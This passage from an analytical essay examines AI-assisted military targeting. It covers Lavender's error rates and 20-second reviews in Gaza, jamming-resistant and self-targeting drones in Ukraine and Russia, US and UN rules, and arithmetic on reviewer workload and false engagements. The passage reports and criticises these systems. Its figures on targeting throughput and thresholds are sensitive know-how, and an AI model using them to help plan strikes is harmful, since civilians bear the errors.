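The alleged 10% is an error rate for Lavender's marks, not for Lavender and its reviewers together. The combined rate depends on what the reviewers catch. Suppose that Lavender marks 100 people, 10 of them wrongly:

| What reviewers do | Militants approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Reject only women, who are 2 of the 10 wrong marks | 90 | 8 | 8% |
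| Catch half the wrong marks | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| Catch 8 wrong marks, but also reject 10 militants | 80 | 2 | 2% |

Later steps can add errors. According to Abraham, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool, and warned that phone location is too imprecise for these strikes and that people in a war may change phones. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the target was not in the house. If reviewers approved everyone in the example and the intended person was at home four times in five, only 72 of 100 strikes would hit a militant. None of these figures includes relatives killed in strikes on correctly identified men.

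The 10% also depends heavily on the threshold. Lavender reportedly analysed data on about 2.3 million people (Faris, 2026, *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*). If 3,700 of the 37,000 marks were wrong, the system wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600. If a looser threshold had doubled that rate to one in 300 without finding any more militants, 18% of the list would have been wrong.

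Such an error rate is hard to measure. The training method uses confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians, so somebody has to investigate a sample of the marks separately. The result depends on how they chose the sample and whom they counted as a militant, and outsiders can't examine either. Analysts might disagree about whether someone with a loose connection to Hamas was marked correctly.

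### Over-trust, or orders to find more targets?

The testimony about Lavender only partly fits the description of automation bias, although the system has become a standard example of it. One witness trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier, and said that "the machine did it coldly", which made the job easier. However, the officers reportedly knew about the 10% error rate, so they did not necessarily overestimate the machine when they accepted its mistakes. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, did not know how reliable their robot was.

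The pressure for targets may explain more. Witnesses told the Guardian that superiors had shouted at them to bring more targets, whatever the consequences. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not hit 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

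In the threshold rule, orders like these give missed engagements more weight relative to false ones, so officers who follow them accept weaker evidence. This can happen even when everyone understands the machine. Better information about its reliability would then have changed little, because the officers' superiors had already decided that more errors were acceptable. Abraham and Szor go further and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. The military categorically rejects this and says it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm.

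The number of targets alone does not explain a 20-second check. The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Nine people working eight-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each target, and 54 people could have spent an hour. Reviewers would also have had to check the targets they rejected, and many of the 15,000 were buildings rather than people on Lavender's list. Even so, a large army could probably have found enough people to take longer if its commanders had wanted to.

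### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Radio jamming is the main reason for giving drones in Ukraine more autonomy. With *terminal guidance*, a pilot flying by video picks a target, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. In a report for the US think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

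This figure measures how often the drone hits its target, not whether it was the right target. If pilots choose a wrong target in 5 of every 100 attacks, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% increases correct hits per 100 attacks from about 14 to 71, and wrong hits from fewer than one to almost four. One hit in 20 is wrong in both cases. The number of wrong hits would rise fivefold if pilots made as many attacks as before, but would not rise if they made only enough to destroy the same targets.

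Reliable figures for how many attack drones one person supervises in Ukraine don't seem to be public. The best available evidence suggests that such figures would miss much of an operator's work. Matveieva and Navumau interviewed twelve operators in active combat, and Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop?* (2026) summarises the results. The operators mostly maintained, repaired and coordinated a changing mix of military, commercial and donated equipment, whereas laboratory participants who each supervised four drones did not have to repair them. When the operators were exhausted, the whole system became less reliable.

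### Drones that choose their own targets

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two attacks that became public in 2026. In the earlier one, about two years before, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Ars Technica reported in June 2026 that the attack was a one-time test.

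The number of people who launched the ten drones hardly matters for supervision, because nobody chose the individual targets. Their workload during the attack could have been close to zero. Supervision depended on what they knew about the field before the launch. If they had wrongly believed that only enemy soldiers were there, they would have had no later chance to discover the mistake, much as the Gettysburg's crew would have had none if it had fired without a radio or radar.

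In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed it was steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

On this account, the drone crashed on the way to its target rather than mistaking the civilians for propane tanks. A test of how well its software recognises tanks could therefore have missed the danger even if the software scored perfectly. A person with a working video link might have steered the drone away, although a crash can happen too quickly for anyone to react.

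A person can still limit an autonomous drone before launch. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and hit its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such a map can keep a drone away from a village only if the person drawing it knows where the villagers are.

### What the rules ask of operators

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and training must cover the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy. In July 2026, Just Security was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised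 the directive since.

These requirements would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who were never told that tests had found misclassified tracks. But "appropriate" can mean anything from approving each attack to choosing an area on a map. The directive binds only the US military, and because it covers weapon systems, it probably wouldn't apply to a database that proposes names for analysts to review.

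At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

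Shortly before the decision, Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticised the experts' latest report. The report's language covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link to the drone, only the choices made before launch are left. At that point the operator has chosen a type of target but has not seen the particular one the drone will hit.

None of these rules directly covers the information about the enemy that operators receive before a mission. Humanitarian law requires attackers to verify that a target is military, which should include questioning a doubtful briefing. The directive requires training on the machine, but neither it nor humanitarian law requires commanders to state how old their information is, where it came from, or what share of the people in an area they believe to be civilians.

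Nor does either set a limit on how many machines or proposals one person may supervise. Faris argues that rules should control this directly, because human control fails when targets arrive faster than people can question them. The number of reviewers needed is

**(proposals per hour × minutes needed per proposal) ÷ 60**

If a system produces 60 proposals an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, an army needs ten reviewers. With only two, it has to slow the system down, leave most proposals unapproved or accept two-minute checks. Faris works at an Iraqi college of dentistry, but this part of the argument is only arithmetic. Deciding how long a proper check takes is harder, and an army in a hurry could declare that two minutes is enough.

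The directive requires realistic testing, but it sets no maximum rate of false engagements for an operator and machine working together. Armies could measure part of this rate by secretly adding known civilians to the lists that analysts review, with a safeguard to prevent any strike on them. Even if reviewers rejected all of 60 planted civilians, they might still approve as many as one civilian in 20 over the long run. An army would need about 300 rejections without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 100. It would also have to add known militants to the lists, because reviewers who rejected everyone would pass the first test.

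### Should a person have to approve every attack?

The strongest practical argument for requiring human approval is that a reviewer can only remove attacks from those a machine proposes. If the proposals stay the same, a reviewer who catches even a few wrong ones reduces false engagements. A person may also notice things the software was not built to look for. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

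But adding a reviewer may change which targets are proposed. Suppose a strict setting puts 5 civilians on a target list that nobody reviews. If commanders loosen the setting because a person will now check the list, and it then includes 20 civilians, even a reviewer who catches half of them lets 10 through, twice as many as before. Ben Daniel makes the related objection that individual approvals can make mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

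Requiring approval also makes it easier to say who is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a particular attack, so a commander whose drones kill in ways the commander could not foresee is unlikely to face prosecution. If each attack needed approval, there would at least be an identifiable person who chose the target. But the blame could fall on a junior analyst who had 20 seconds to decide, while the person who set that pace escapes it.

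A strict requirement for human approval would mainly rule out drones that find new targets after losing their link to the pilot, such as those at Bakhmut. Opponents can point out that a drone that needs permission is useless when jamming cuts the link, but with terminal guidance the pilot can approve the target beforehand. The case for an exception is stronger for missile defence, because people often can't approve each shot in time and civilians are rarely in the path of a ballistic missile.

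People also attack the wrong targets without AI. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. About twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

The three reports may have been less independent than they seemed. Suppose the odds that enemies were there were even beforehand, and each report was three times as likely if they were there as if they were not. Three independent reports would make the probability of an enemy 96%. But if the snipers and gunners saw movement and called it hostile because of the intercepts, their reports added little, and the probability was closer to 75%. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants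 people to make the decisions in close ground combat.

One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, and neither are the friendly-fire cases at Nasiriyah and Kandahar. The simulations show that such errors are common, at least under pressure. In Taylor's experiment, 28% of police officers who had heard nothing about a weapon shot a man holding a phone. An imperfect machine could do better than that, but nobody has published a comparison of people, machines, and people approving machines' decisions on the same targets in a real war.

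An army could also require the person and the machine to agree before firing. Faris describes fire-control systems in which the AI can only block a shot that a soldier wants to take. If a soldier would wrongly fire on 20% of harmless people and the software on 10%, and their mistakes were independent, both would agree to fire on only 2%. But if each recognised 90% of hostile targets, together they would miss 19%, while either alone would miss 10%. The protection for harmless people would shrink if the same darkness or smoke misled both, or if the soldier began to assume that the software would stop any bad shot.
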